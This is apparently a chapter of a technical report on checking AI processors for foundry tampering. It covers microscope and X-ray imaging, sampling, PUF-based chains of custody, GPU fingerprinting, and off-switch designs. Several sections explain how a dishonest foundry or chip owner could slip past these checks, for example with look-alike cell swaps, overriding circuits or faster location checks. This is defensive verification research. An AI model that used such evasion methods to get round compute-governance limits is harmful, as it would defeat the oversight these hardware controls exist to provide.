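Electrical tests detect a Trojan only through its effects, whereas an image shows the circuit itself. An examiner can compare the image with the designer's layout file, without a golden chip. The sharpest practical images of a whole chip come from an electron microscope, but preparing a chip for one destroys it. A buyer can therefore examine only a sample of chips this way, not the ones that will go into the data centre.

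### How examiners compare a chip with its layout

A chip is built in layers, with the transistors at the bottom and metal wiring above them. Most of its digital logic consists of standard cells, small ready-made groups of transistors that each do one simple job, such as inverting a signal. Designers choose these cells from a library of hundreds of types. Filler cells, which perform no logic, close the gaps between the other cells.

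Because the cells are at the bottom of the chip, an examiner can reach them from the underside without removing the wiring. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) describes one examination method.

1. A milling machine thinned the chip from below, and a chemical etch removed the remaining silicon under the cells.
2. A scanning electron microscope swept a beam across the exposed surface and recorded the electrons that came back. Vias, the small vertical connections between layers, show up as bright dots.
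3. Software stitched the pictures into one large image and flipped it, since a view from below is a mirror image of the layout.
4. The software then lined the image up with the layout file, which gives the type and position of every cell. Stitching errors had distorted the image slightly, so rotating and shifting it was not enough.
5. A program cut out the picture of each cell. Where the layout had a filler cell, the program looked for vias, which would mean that somebody had added logic there. Where the layout had a logic cell, it compared the picture with that of another cell of the same type.

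A person then has to check every mismatch, because dust and blurred images cause many of them. The first step destroys the chip by removing silicon that its transistors need to work.

Imaging the chip from below is quick, but it leaves most of the wiring unchecked. If a foundry kept every cell in place but rerouted one wire so that a counter never reached its maximum, the cells would still match the layout. To find that change, a laboratory has to delayer the chip, removing one thin layer at a time and photographing what lies beneath, which takes far more work.

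### The 2023 test on four generations of chip

Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing process with a length in nanometres. The label no longer matches any real dimension, but a smaller number means smaller, more densely packed transistors. Moos had already designed chips in four generations and had them manufactured, so the team had both the layouts and the silicon. Nobody can add a Trojan to a finished chip, so he changed the design files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. Each chip then differed from its file in ten random places. In four, the chip had a logic cell that the file didn't show, and in the other six, the chip and the file had different types of cell. The colleagues who searched for the differences did not know what or where they were.

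| Process | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Time to take the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | about 36 hours |

The searchers found 37 of the 40 altered cells among 3.4 million, and their 517 false alarms are few enough for a person to check by eye. This is far better than the electrical tests achieved with changes of this size. Imaging can also reveal a dormant Trojan, because the added cells still appear in the picture.

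All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. The team blamed the images, which were noisier at this size. They also said a speck of dust or a hair could hide a whole row of cells. They expected a clean room, a microscope built for chips and better software to help.

### Cells that look the same

They were partly right. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same pictures with a new method that compares only the positions of the vias. They combined up to 50 examples of each type of cell to remove most of the noise and see what that type normally looks like. Their method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the first team had missed, and reduced the false alarms for replaced cells on the 28 nm chip from 343 to 91. On the 65 nm chip, it raised over 5,000 false alarms, compared with 6 for the old method,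 because it mistook bright flaws in the pictures for vias. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using both methods together.

The original changes were random, but a saboteur would choose which cells to change. Dorschel and colleagues therefore also compared every pair of cells that have the same width but do different jobs. They found pairs with identical via patterns in three of the four libraries: one at 90 nm, one at 40 nm and five at 28 nm. The 65 nm library had no exact matches, but its closest pairs were nearly identical. If somebody swapped one cell of an identical pair for the other, even a perfect image of the vias would not reveal the swap. Also imaging the lowest layer of wiring would help distinguish some pairs, but probably not the closest ones.

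Cells at 28 nm also resembled each other more on average than cells in the older generations, and Dorschel and colleagues predict that the trend will continue. This matters for AI processors, which now use processes labelled 5 nm or less. But they base the prediction on a single 28 nm library, and they mention earlier work that found no identical pairs in a 55 nm library.

The remedy is for the designer to tell the layout software not to use any cell that has a look-alike. At 28 nm this meant excluding nine types of cell, which made a test design only 0.013 per cent larger and increased its power use by only 0.022 per cent. The foundry still has the excluded cells in its library, but it can't swap them into the design unnoticed. The designer has to take this precaution before manufacture, because an inspector can't make up for its absence with a better microscope.

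### Can a microscope reveal changed doping?

Becker and colleagues argued in 2013 that even close optical inspection would miss their dopant-level Trojans, because changing the doping leaves every shape and wire as designed. A year later, Sugawara and colleagues reported that an electron microscope could reveal such changes.

Researchers polished a test chip down to the contacts, the points where the wiring meets the transistors. Transistors with different doping looked almost the same under an optical microscope, but under an electron microscope some contacts were bright and others dark. The electron beam charges the surface, and the doping under each contact determines how easily electrons from the silicon below can neutralize that charge. Contacts that stay charged look darker because they pull back some of the electrons the beam knocks out. Engineers already used this effect, called passive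 voltage contrast, to find faults in chips.

The original claim is therefore right about optical microscopes, but the Trojans are not invisible. Finding them takes more work, because the examiner has to photograph one extra layer, and telling all the kinds of doping apart can take up to 16 times as many pictures. The test chip came from a 180 nm process, many generations behind current AI processors. Dorschel and colleagues expect that good images of a whole modern chip would be expensive and hard to obtain this way, and would reserve the method for cases that justify the cost. Preparing the samples is also still difficult. *High-Quality Passive Voltage Contrast Imaging* (2026) reports that they pick up contamination from the air between the polishing equipment and the microscope, and therefore combines the two in one machine.

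Imaging helps little in detecting a trip point that the foundry has shifted within tolerance. Sugawara's team distinguished one type of doping from another, but a small shift could come from a slight difference in the amount of doping or in the heat applied during manufacturing. The altered chip would match its layout in every image, and untampered chips vary in the same properties. A better check is to measure trip points across many lots and compare them to a trusted average.

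### An AI processor under the electron microscope

Advanced chips have more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre (Senn, 2024, *New X-ray world record*). At that density, the 80 billion transistors of an H100 take up about 800 square millimetres. The 28 nm chip in the 2023 test measured 0.96 square millimetres and took about 36 hours to photograph. At the same speed, one microscope would need roughly 30,000 hours for the H100, or almost three and a half years. The H100's smaller cells would add to this time because they need sharper pictures, and halving a pixel's width quadruples the number of pixels. A microscope built for the job, which the 2023 team did not have, would reduce it.

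There would also be more false alarms. If an H100 had one cell for every ten transistors, the 28 nm error rate would produce about 2 million, too many for anyone to check by eye.

Examining only the enforcement circuit is more realistic. Petrie's 10,000 off-switch blocks would take up about 4 square millimetres, which one microscope could photograph in about 150 hours at the 2023 speed. An examiner would probably notice a missing block or cells added to a block. But a foundry could add a circuit elsewhere on the chip that overrides the blocks, and pictures of the blocks alone would not show it.

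### X-rays and infrared light

X-rays pass through silicon and metal, so in principle they can show every layer of a chip without removing any. The sharpest method is ptychography. An X-ray beam moves across the sample in small overlapping steps, a detector records the scattering pattern at each step, and a computer works out the image that would produce all the patterns. Repeating the scan from many angles gives a three-dimensional picture.

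In 2024 a team led from the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland used X-ray ptychography to image part of an AMD processor at a record resolution of 4 nanometres. Earlier scans had typically reached about 15 nanometres, too coarse for the smallest transistors, although researchers had recently managed 7 for a small volume. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) attributes the improvement to short bursts of X-rays, which allowed the team to correct for a slight wobble in the beam. Collecting the data took 40 hours, and an upgrade to the X-ray source could in theory cut this to one hour.

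The team destroyed the chip before scanning it, although news reports presented the technique as a way to look inside a chip without destroying it. The sample was less than 5 micrometres across and, according to a caption in EPFL's *X-ray world record*, was cut out of the processor with an ion beam. An H100 has room for 32 million squares of 5 by 5 micrometres. Scanning them all would take about 146,000 years at 40 hours each, or about 3,700 years at one hour each.

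Larger areas can be imaged at lower resolution. The instrument described in *LamNI* scans flat samples at an angle, which suits chips better than rotating a thin pillar. It imaged a piece of a 16 nm chip about 49 micrometres square and 8 micrometres deep, at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres. By joining many scans, it can cover up to 12 by 12 millimetres, less than a fifth of an H100's area. In *High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography*, Batey, Rau and Cipiccia (2022) scanned a cube with 20-micrometre sides in under three hours. Covering an H100 at that rate would take up to about 680 years.

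Resolution is hard to improve because the number of X-ray photons needed to image a given volume grows with the inverse fourth power of the resolution, according to *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*. Going from 15 nanometres to 4 takes about 200 times as many. In practice, such intense beams come from synchrotrons, which are particle accelerators the size of a large building, and few countries have one. Laboratory machines are much weaker. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026), a laboratory instrument resolved features of 160 nanometres, while commercial ones typically manage 300 to 1,000. That may be enough to check the thick upper wiring of an AI processor, but it is too coarse to distinguish individual transistors, which are about 100 nanometres apart at a density of 100 million per square millimetre.

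X-rays are more useful for examining one suspicious spot. An off-switch block of 40,000 transistors would be about 20 micrometres square, the width of the cube that Batey's team scanned. At 4 nanometres, the same block would need 16 of the small samples, or about 27 days of scanning at the 2024 speed. The chip may still not survive. *BeST* (2026), an X-ray experiment on a 40 nm microcontroller, still required exposing the silicon and thinning it from the back.

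Infrared imaging is gentler and much cheaper. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a camera can photograph the circuit through the back of a chip if nothing opaque covers that side. The engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang developed a method for doing this to packaged chips, but its resolution is too low to inspect individual cells, according to *Researchers Spot Silicon-Level Hardware Trojans in Chips*. Light needs a wavelength of about a micrometre or more to pass through silicon, and an ordinary microscope can't separate details much smaller than half a wavelength. On an AI processor, a spot about half a micrometre across covers around 25 transistors.

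A buyer could use infrared imaging on every chip to check that the large blocks are in the right places. This would expose a chip of a different design, and perhaps a large added circuit. It would not reveal a few replaced cells, and certainly not a change in doping.

### How many chips to examine

Since a detailed examination destroys the chip, the buyer has to choose a sample. Suppose a share *p* of the chips in a large order is tampered. A chip picked at random is untampered with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* chips picked at random are all untampered with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of including at least one tampered chip, this has to be 0.05 or less, which gives

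*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

With 1 per cent of chips tampered, the result is −2.996 ÷ −0.01005, or 298.1, so the buyer has to examine 299. With 0.1 per cent tampered, the buyer has to examine 2,995. Dividing 3 by *p* gives nearly the same answers.

The laboratory may fail to recognise a tampered chip in the sample. If it recognises a share *r* of the tampered chips it examines, *p* in the formula becomes *r* × *p*. At 90 per cent recognition, 0.01 becomes 0.009, and the number of chips to examine rises from 299 to 332.

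| Share of chips tampered | Laboratory recognises all | Recognises 90% | Recognises 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 10% | 29 | 32 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 332 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,328 | 5,990 |

These figures assume that the laboratory's misses are independent, as they would be if dust covered the altered cell on one chip but not on the next. Misses are often correlated, however. If the foundry has swapped two cells that look identical, the laboratory will miss the change on every chip. "90 per cent recognition" may then mean that the method reveals nine kinds of tampering out of ten, and examining more chips will not help it reveal the tenth.

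The first row is encouraging, because a foundry that alters a mask alters every chip printed with it. Examining one or two chips may be enough to find such a change, if the method can reveal it at all. But at the 2023 speed, one microscope would take about 1,000 years to photograph 299 whole AI processors. It would take about five years to photograph only their off-switch blocks, and ten microscopes could do that in six months.

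The off-switch design could reduce this further, because a foundry would have to alter most of a chip's blocks to free it that way. If more than half the blocks are altered, five chosen at random will include an altered one at least 97 per cent of the time. An examiner could therefore look at a few blocks on each of many chips, but would miss an overriding circuit elsewhere on a chip.

### Who picks the sample, and what a clean one proves

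The formula holds only if every chip has the same chance of being picked. A factory that knows which chips the laboratory will examine can make those properly. It would know if the laboratory always took the first chips of each lot, announced the serial numbers in advance, or asked the factory to send samples. The chips therefore have to be chosen after manufacture, by a random draw that the factory can't predict or influence. Whoever makes the draw should collect the chips in person so that nobody can swap them on the way. An owner who wants to escape the limit shouldn't choose the chips either. Who could choose them under an agreement is a question for the audit.

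The laboratory also has to draw chips from across the whole order. Suppose a foundry has altered every chip in 1 per cent of its lots. If the laboratory takes its 299 chips from only ten lots, it has about a 10 per cent chance of including an altered lot, however many chips it takes from each.

Even with a properly drawn sample, a clean result applies to the order as a whole and gives little information about any one chip. In an order of 100,000, 299 clean chips are good evidence that fewer than 1,000 are tampered in a way the laboratory can recognise. If 100 were tampered, the sample would miss them all about 74 per cent of the time. The result also doesn't mean the order is 95 per cent likely to be clean, since that depends on how likely tampering was to begin with. The laboratory destroys the chips it clears, but it can record their electrical fingerprints first, as Agrawal and colleagues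 proposed, and compare the surviving chips with those, within the limits of electrical tests.

Sampling works worst against someone who needs only a few tampered chips. If ten chips in an order of 100,000 had been tampered with, the buyer would have to destroy about 26,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of examining at least one of the ten.

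## What does a PUF-based chain of custody prove?

Imaging a sample of chips is good evidence about the rest of the order only if nobody swaps the rest on the way to the data centre. Serial numbers and secret keys can't rule out a swap, because anyone can print a serial number, and somebody who extracts a key from one chip can copy it into another. A physical unclonable function (PUF) is harder to copy, because its responses depend on process variation, which even the foundry can't fully control. A buyer who reads the PUF at each handover can keep a chain of custody, a record that the same physical chip passed from each named holder to the next. But the record starts at enrolment, when somebody first reads the PUF, so a chip that the foundry altered before then enters the record as genuine.

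### How process variation becomes an identity

The simplest PUFs use ordinary memory. A memory cell in a processor has two matching halves, and it holds a 1 or a 0 depending on which half is on. At power-on the halves compete, and small differences in their transistors' threshold voltages usually decide the outcome. Most cells therefore start at the same value every time, although nobody could predict that value from the design. In *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity*, Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi (2026) treat the cell's address as the challenge and its start-up value as the response. Some cells are so evenly balanced that noise decides their start-up values, which change from one start to the next. Heat, supply voltage and ageing can change the start-up values of other cells.

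A delay-based PUF compares speeds instead. *TroPUF* (Marcarelli and Rezaei, 2026) studies four designs, the simplest of which is the arbiter PUF. Two signals enter a chain of stages together, and each bit of the challenge sets one stage either to pass them straight on or to swap their paths. The paths are designed to be equal but differ slightly on the actual chip, and a circuit at the end outputs a 1 or a 0 depending on which signal arrives first. A chain of 64 stages has 2⁶⁴ possible challenges.

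With so many challenges, a verifier can use each one only once, so an overheard response is useless afterwards. A memory PUF has only as many responses as cells, so the chip normally keeps them secret and computes a cryptographic key from them. To prove its identity, the chip signs a fresh random number with the key. A single wrong bit would produce a different key, so the chip first corrects noise in the responses using extra data recorded at enrolment. Designers aim to keep wrong keys below one in a million or even one in a billion attempts, according to *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (Maringer and Hiller, 2025).

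### How close a match has to be

A verifier who compares responses directly has to accept some differences, since no two readings are quite the same. Suppose a response has 256 bits, and each has a 10 per cent chance of changing between readings.

1. Re-reading the same chip changes 256 × 0.1, or about 26, bits on average. The standard deviation is √(256 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 4.8.
2. Two different chips agree on any one bit half the time by luck, so they differ in about 128 bits. The standard deviation is √(256 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 8.
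3. The verifier accepts a chip if at most 64 bits differ. The cut-off is (64 − 25.6) ÷ 4.8 = 8 standard deviations above the average for the same chip, and (128 − 64) ÷ 8 = 8 below the average for a different one.

At that distance, an exact calculation gives fewer than two wrong rejections in a trillion readings of genuine chips, and about one wrong acceptance in four thousand trillion readings of other chips. A registry of a million chips contains about 500 billion pairs, but the chance that any pair would match by accident is about 1 in 8,000.

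The calculation assumes that the bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. If 70 per cent of all cells start at 1, two chips differ in only about 108 bits on average. Although the cut-off is still five and a half standard deviations below that average, about 5,000 pairs in the same registry would match by accident. A designer can make up for this with longer responses.

### From first power-on to the data centre

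*Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (Raj, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) describes CITADEL, a security subsystem designed at the University of Florida that shows how the whole chain could work. CITADEL occupies part of a larger chip and has its own small processor, which starts before the main one.

1. Enrolment. The chip powers on for the first time, normally in a test facility. CITADEL reads PUF cells scattered among the chip's blocks, combines the readings and computes a 256-bit identity from them. Each PUF bit costs about six logic gates.
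2. Registration. The chip sends its identity, in encrypted form, to an online registry. The registry rejects any identity it already holds, so two chips can't share an entry. It also records the chip's current stage of life, its PUF responses and the keys that unlock parts of its circuitry.
3. Transfer. CITADEL divides a chip's life into five stages: manufacture and test, packaging, deployment, recall, and end of life. Whoever moves a chip to the next stage needs a 256-bit key for that particular step, and the registry records the move.
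4. Challenge on arrival. When the new holder first switches the chip on, CITADEL reads the PUF again, and the registry compares the identity and the stage with its record. If they disagree, the chip goes back to its previous stage. CITADEL lets the main processor start only after a successful check.
5. Repeated checks in service. CITADEL can repeat the check whenever the chip starts. An AI processor may run for months without a restart, however, so a regulator would also want checks at random times. That is awkward for an ordinary memory PUF, whose start-up values exist only at power-on.

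After a recall, the manufacturer can enrol a chip again or retire it. A retired chip can't start normally, which is meant to stop recyclers from selling it as new.

CITADEL increased the area of three test designs by 10.5 to 17.5 per cent, although Raj and colleagues call the overhead minimal. Those designs were small, and the added area matters less on a large chip. In a 45 nm process, the central subsystem takes up about 0.76 square millimetres, less than a thousandth of the area of an H100. These figures come from design software, not from manufactured chips.

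### When nobody trusts the test facility

At enrolment, nobody outside the test facility can recognise the chip yet, so dishonest staff could copy its identity as the chip sends it to the registry and enrol a counterfeit under it. CITADEL defends against this with a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer that handles secret keys. The chip sits inside this module during enrolment, and the module supplies the key that encrypts the chip's messages to the registry. CITADEL also holds other blocks of the chip in reset so that they can't read the identity from shared wires.

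Raj and colleagues assume that an attacker could destroy the module but not corrupt what it does, and they compare the module to a cash machine. This step depends entirely on that assumption. Somebody has to build, deliver and inspect the module, which also contains chips from a foundry. Guarding a few modules is still much easier than guarding 100,000 chips.

The module can't make the facility enrol every chip. Staff could declare some good chips faulty and sell them privately, and a buyer who wants to avoid a safety limit may prefer a chip that nobody has registered. CITADEL makes an unregistered chip less useful, because parts of its circuitry work only after the registry supplies the unlocking keys. Without such a lock, the chip would run normally, and inspectors would discover it only by checking the chips in the data centre against the registry.

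Raj and colleagues leave Trojans out of the threat model for this version of CITADEL. They say a designer could add a block to detect them, and on that basis they credit CITADEL with Trojan detection when comparing it with other security architectures. The version they built and measured protects against counterfeiting, overproduction, reverse engineering and illegal recycling.

### What a match establishes

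A match shows that the PUF that produced today's response is the one somebody enrolled under that entry, assuming the response came from the chip itself and not from a copied key or a recording.

| What somebody did | Does the check expose it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted another chip of the same model | Yes | About half the bits differ |
| Cloned the chip from its design | Yes | The clone has its own process variation |
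| Relabelled a used or slower chip | Yes, if the registry records the model and history | The response leads to the original entry |
| Sold chips outside the order | Yes, if somebody checks them | They have no entry |
| Altered the chip before enrolment | No | The altered chip is the one in the registry |
| Altered another part of the chip after enrolment | Almost never | The PUF cells are unchanged |
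| Ran the forbidden work on other chips | No | The enrolled chips still respond correctly |

If a foundry had shifted every chip's trip point, the memory cells would still start up in their own random patterns, so every chip would get an entry and match it in every later check. The chain of custody would then prove only that nobody had swapped the weakened chips after their entries were recorded.

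Custody records make other evidence more useful. If a laboratory draws its sample from enrolled chips and the buyer later matches the rest to their registry entries, the laboratory's findings apply to the chips that the data centre installs. If an inspector later finds an altered sensor in a chip that still matches its entry, nobody swapped the chip, and the inspector can use the registry to find other chips from the same lot.

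An ordinary PUF is a poor detector of later changes because it measures only its own cells. An attacker with a laboratory could cut a wire in the licence check a few millimetres away without affecting those cells. Even damage to the PUF itself might go undetected. Suppose an edit destroyed 50 of the 256 cells and left each stuck at a random value. About 25 of those would differ from the enrolled response, and about 21 of the others would differ because of ordinary noise. The total of 46 is well below the cut-off of 64.

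A PUF on one chip also can't authenticate the components around it. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi point out that a device can contain authentic chips and still be compromised if somebody has modified or replaced another part.

### Measuring the package as well

An enclosure PUF takes its readings from the package around the chip, so breaking in changes the identity. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) describes a foil, 18.5 by 9 centimetres, that wraps around a whole circuit board. The foil contains two layers of copper electrodes, and each electrode is 0.1 millimetres wide. The electrodes store charge where they cross, in amounts that depend on small manufacturing variations. A circuit inside the foil takes 128 readings of the differences between crossings and computes a key from them, which the device needs to decrypt all its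 other keys. A drill 0.3 millimetres wide destroys two electrodes, which should change the readings enough to make the key wrong.

Older enclosures rely on sensors that need a battery for the life of the device. The foil needs no power while the device is off, because any damage will still be there when the circuit measures it again at the next start. O'Gara and colleagues say a foil enclosure could also check for tampering while the device is running.

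Readings change even without an attack. Garb and colleagues found that warming a similar cover from 20 °C to 60 °C shifted some capacitance readings by about 20 femtofarads, more than ten times the standard deviation of the noise. The device therefore has to correct errors, but the same correction could also correct some of the changes caused by drilling and give the attacker the right key. Garb's team designed a code that corrects ordinary noise but leaves somebody who drills through the foil with too little information to recover the key. In simulation, it achieved 100-bit security, meaning an attacker would have to try about 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities.

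More security might require a larger foil. Maringer and Hiller calculate that 128-bit security requires at least 459 PUF cells in one practical scenario, while this foil provides 128 readings. The comparison is rough because the two papers use different assumptions.

Using such an enclosure for AI chips raises further problems. Petrie and Aarne warn that generating the key might take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond to an attack within milliseconds, so a FlexHEG might need both. Losing the key disables an accelerator only if the accelerator can't work without the data that the key decrypts, such as its firmware. An attacker who obtained one decrypted copy, perhaps from a single employee of the manufacturer, could use it on every captured device. Whenever the device computes the key, the key also passes through wires and registers that a probe might read. Maintenance would be difficult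 too, because opening the enclosure for a repair destroys the key.

An enclosure PUF's foil is wrapped around the finished board and then enrolled, so the PUF can detect later tampering with the chip inside but not anything the foundry did.

### Attacks on the PUF and its records

An arbiter PUF is less secure than its huge number of possible challenges suggests. Each stage gives one signal or the other a small, fixed lead, and the challenge determines how these leads add up. About 65 numbers can therefore describe a chain of 64 stages. Someone who collects enough challenges and their responses can estimate those numbers with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and predict the remaining responses without the chip.

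Designers have responded by combining several chains or feeding the result of one stage into a later one. Marcarelli and Rezaei cite research showing that greater complexity doesn't by itself make a PUF unpredictable. A more reliable defence is to keep the responses inside the chip and reveal only signatures made with a key. A memory PUF has no formula for an attacker to learn, because each cell varies separately, but anyone who reads all its cells has a complete copy of its responses.

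Ageing gradually weakens a match. If the noise in the 256-bit example rose from 10 to 20 per cent, the same chip would differ from its enrolled response in about 51 bits, and about 2 per cent of genuine readings would exceed the cut-off. Raising the cut-off to 85 would solve this and still keep it more than five standard deviations below the average difference for other chips. The verifier could also re-enrol ageing chips, but each new enrolment gives someone another chance to enrol a different chip.

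The registry is also an attractive target. A thief could use stolen PUF responses to imitate the chips, and anyone able to change the entries could make a counterfeit look genuine. CITADEL's registry also holds unlocking keys, so a theft would be even more damaging. If a chip computes a signing key from its PUF, the registry can store only the matching public key, which can't be used to imitate the chip. The entries could still be altered, so it matters who runs the registry.

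Researchers at MIT have developed a method that does not need a registry. MIT News' *Chip-processing method could assist cryptography schemes to keep data secure* describes how they give two neighbouring chips the same fingerprint before a saw separates them. The researchers connect pairs of transistors across the boundary and apply a high voltage under LED light until one transistor in each pair breaks down. Process variation determines which one fails, and the connection produces the same result on both chips. In a prototype pair, the two fingerprints matched with more than 98 per cent reliability.

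The two chips can then authenticate each other without any stored record. The MIT team has in mind paired devices, such as a sensor pill and the patch that receives its signals. For custody, a buyer could keep one chip of each pair and use it to check the other after delivery. But the buyer would have to store a physical twin for every processor, whereas a registry can handle any number of chips from one computer. The researchers create the fingerprint in the foundry because they worry about what happens to a chip afterwards, so their method gives no protection against a dishonest foundry.

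A foundry could also put a Trojan inside the PUF. Engineers judge a PUF mainly by four measures: how much responses differ between chips, how consistent each chip's responses are, whether 0s and 1s are balanced, and how unpredictable the bits are. In July 2026 Marcarelli and Rezaei reported that PUFs with dormant Trojans scored almost the same as clean ones on all four. For example, responses from different chips differed in 48.9 to 50.2 per cent of bits (the ideal is 50 per cent), with or without a Trojan.

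This result came from simulations of the logic, which omitted the physical delays that distinguish one real chip from another. It is also unsurprising, since the measures are calculated from outputs, which a dormant Trojan doesn't change. Still, a buyer should not accept good scores as evidence that a PUF hasn't been tampered with.

### Fingerprints for AI processors already in use

Existing AI processors differ physically in ways that software can measure, so a fingerprint may not need a new circuit. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose using such fingerprints in place of the secret keys in Nvidia's chips, which someone with physical access might extract. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip most AI systems run on.) In their test, the parts of a GPU raced to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reached it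 varied from chip to chip. A number called a seed changed the details of the race, so a verifier could make old recordings useless by using a new seed each time.

Tee and Happel tested 24 Nvidia H200s with two seeds, running each combination ten times, for 480 runs in total. Eight of each ten runs served as the enrolled record and the other two as later checks. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 98.5 to 100. That interval still allows an error rate of 1 per cent, which would be too high for checking a large order.

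The test was also easier than checking custody. The software matched each new reading to the enrolled GPU it most resembled, so it would also match a substitute from outside the registry to one of the enrolled GPUs. To detect a substitution, the verifier needs a limit on how far a reading can differ from an enrolled fingerprint and still count as a match, and the paper doesn't report error rates for such a limit. A chain of custody also requires fingerprints to survive transport, temperature changes and repeated restarts, and Tee and Happel leave testing this for future work.

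During enrolment, the verifier has to record responses for every seed it will use later. Each run lasts about 2.9 seconds. Weekly checks over five years would need 260 seeds, so at eight runs per seed, enrolling one chip would take about an hour and 40 minutes.

Tee and Happel want to use a chip's response time to show roughly where it is, because a signal can't travel faster than light. A small speed-up in the calculation could defeat this. An owner who finished it 1 per cent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough time for a signal to travel 2,900 kilometres through optical fibre and back. The owner could then move the chip that far away without a noticeable delay.

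Researchers have tested GPU fingerprints on a much larger scale for tracking people online. Bitdefender's *Researchers discover how to use GPU based fingerprinting for user tracking* reports that they tested a technique called DrawnApart on 2,550 devices. Adding it to an existing tracking method increased the average time a device could be tracked from 17.5 to 28 days. DrawnApart differs from a PUF-based custody check in method and purpose, but a custody record has to work for years.

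*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) uses a program to measure a different physical property, the time each processing unit in a GPU takes to reach different parts of its memory. The resulting map hardly changed during six hours of heavy use. Alpay and Alpay report 100 per cent accuracy in telling GPUs apart, but this figure comes from only two chips, an RTX 5090 with 170 processing units and an RTX PRO 6000 with 188. Because these are different products, the result doesn't show that the method could detect a swap between two chips of the same model. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for that claim.

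The map is more convincing as a check on chip type. It showed one memory domain in an older V100, two equal groups of processing units in an H200, and two separate pieces of silicon in a newer B200. A customer could use these differences to tell if a provider had supplied an older model under a newer name. The measurements don't show whether the firmware is genuine.

Both methods need only software, so they could be tried on the GPUs in today's data centres. But those chips would be enrolled after their owners had already had them for months or years, and a match could not reveal anything that happened to them during that time.

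## Can the design limit what a dishonest foundry achieves?

Tests, images and fingerprints can find tampering only after the foundry has made the chip. The designer can act earlier by choosing circuits in which a change is harder to hide or gains the saboteur less. This still requires trusting someone, but that party may be easier to check than the foundry.

### Removing trip points, or setting them elsewhere

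A designer can replace some physical measurements with counting. Petrie sketches an off-switch block that needs no random numbers, because it builds each nonce from its own identity number and a count of the licences it has used. The block records each licence by burning an antifuse, a tiny one-time switch, so about 2,000 antifuses are enough for daily licences over five years. A chip with 10,000 such blocks would need about 20 million antifuses.

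This design still depends on a high voltage, supplied from outside the block, to burn its antifuses. Petrie notes that an attacker might disable the voltage source. The count would then stop, the nonce would repeat and an old licence would work again. But a missing burn, unlike weak randomness, is a definite fault that a tester can find. The designer must also still trust the foundry to build the counting logic correctly.

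Tamper sensors can't be fully digital, because they react to physical events. A designer could send a random bit pattern through the mesh of a FlexHEG enclosure and check that it arrives intact. This check would need no trip point to detect a cut wire, but detecting a probe that only touches the wire would still require a measurement.

If a trip point is unavoidable, the designer can make it adjustable and have a separate site set it after fabrication. The site applies a known signal from its own instrument, finds the value at which the sensor acts, and stores a correction in the chip's fuses. In the earlier invented example, the factory accepted trip points from 0.94 to 1.06. If the site can adjust them in steps of 0.01, it can bring every sensor to within 0.005 of 1.00, which removes the foundry's shift of 0.02 along with the natural variation. An average correction of −0.02 over many lots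 also shows that the foundry's sensors have been coming out high.

Calibration takes time on test equipment for every chip, and it lets the site's staff set a wrong trip point. The designer can limit the error they could introduce by keeping the range of corrections small, and someone else can remeasure a sample of chips. The foundry also builds the circuit that applies the correction. It could make a sensor that behaves well on the calibration bench but drifts when it is hot or old. The site would therefore have to calibrate at more than one temperature, and even that wouldn't reveal drift from ageing.

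Calibration also reduces the safety margin needed to design for the worst accepted chip. If it narrows the tolerance from 30 per cent to 3 per cent, the margin may cause only a few additional false alarms. The designer still relies on honest measurements and on the sensor staying within its tolerance for years.

### Many blocks from one foundry

The thousands of blocks in Petrie's off-switch are a strong defence against somebody who attacks a finished chip. If a laboratory has a 99 per cent chance of disabling each of 10,000 blocks, an average of 100 will survive, and one is enough to spoil a computation. If the attempts are independent, the chance that none survives is about 2 in 10⁴⁴.

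This arithmetic does not hold if a single change affects every block. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the foundry has made such a change, the chance that all the blocks fail together is at least 1 per cent, however many blocks the design has.

Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block so that no single weakness unlocks the chip. Some would have a different layout or signature algorithm, and some would use no cryptography at all. A block without cryptography holds 10,000 secret bits, and a valid licence has to contain 50 that the block picks at random. After five years of roughly monthly licences, an eavesdropper could know half the bits and would have to guess 25 of the 50 in a new licence. That leaves about 34 million possibilities, which would take about a year to try because the block allows only one guess a second.

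Using different kinds of block gives a dishonest foundry more circuits to understand and alter, and gives an examiner more places to notice a change. But the foundry has the layout of every kind of block, makes them all from the same transistors, and builds the clock that the one-second delay depends on.

### Chips from different foundries

A more independent design checks licences on separate chips from different foundries and compares their answers. Only the small checking circuit has to be duplicated, but each foundry's process requires its own layout and masks. The rule for combining the answers determines what a dishonest foundry can do.

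| Arrangement | One dishonest foundry | Two that collude |
|---|---|---|
| One checking chip | Can free the processor or block it | Does not apply |
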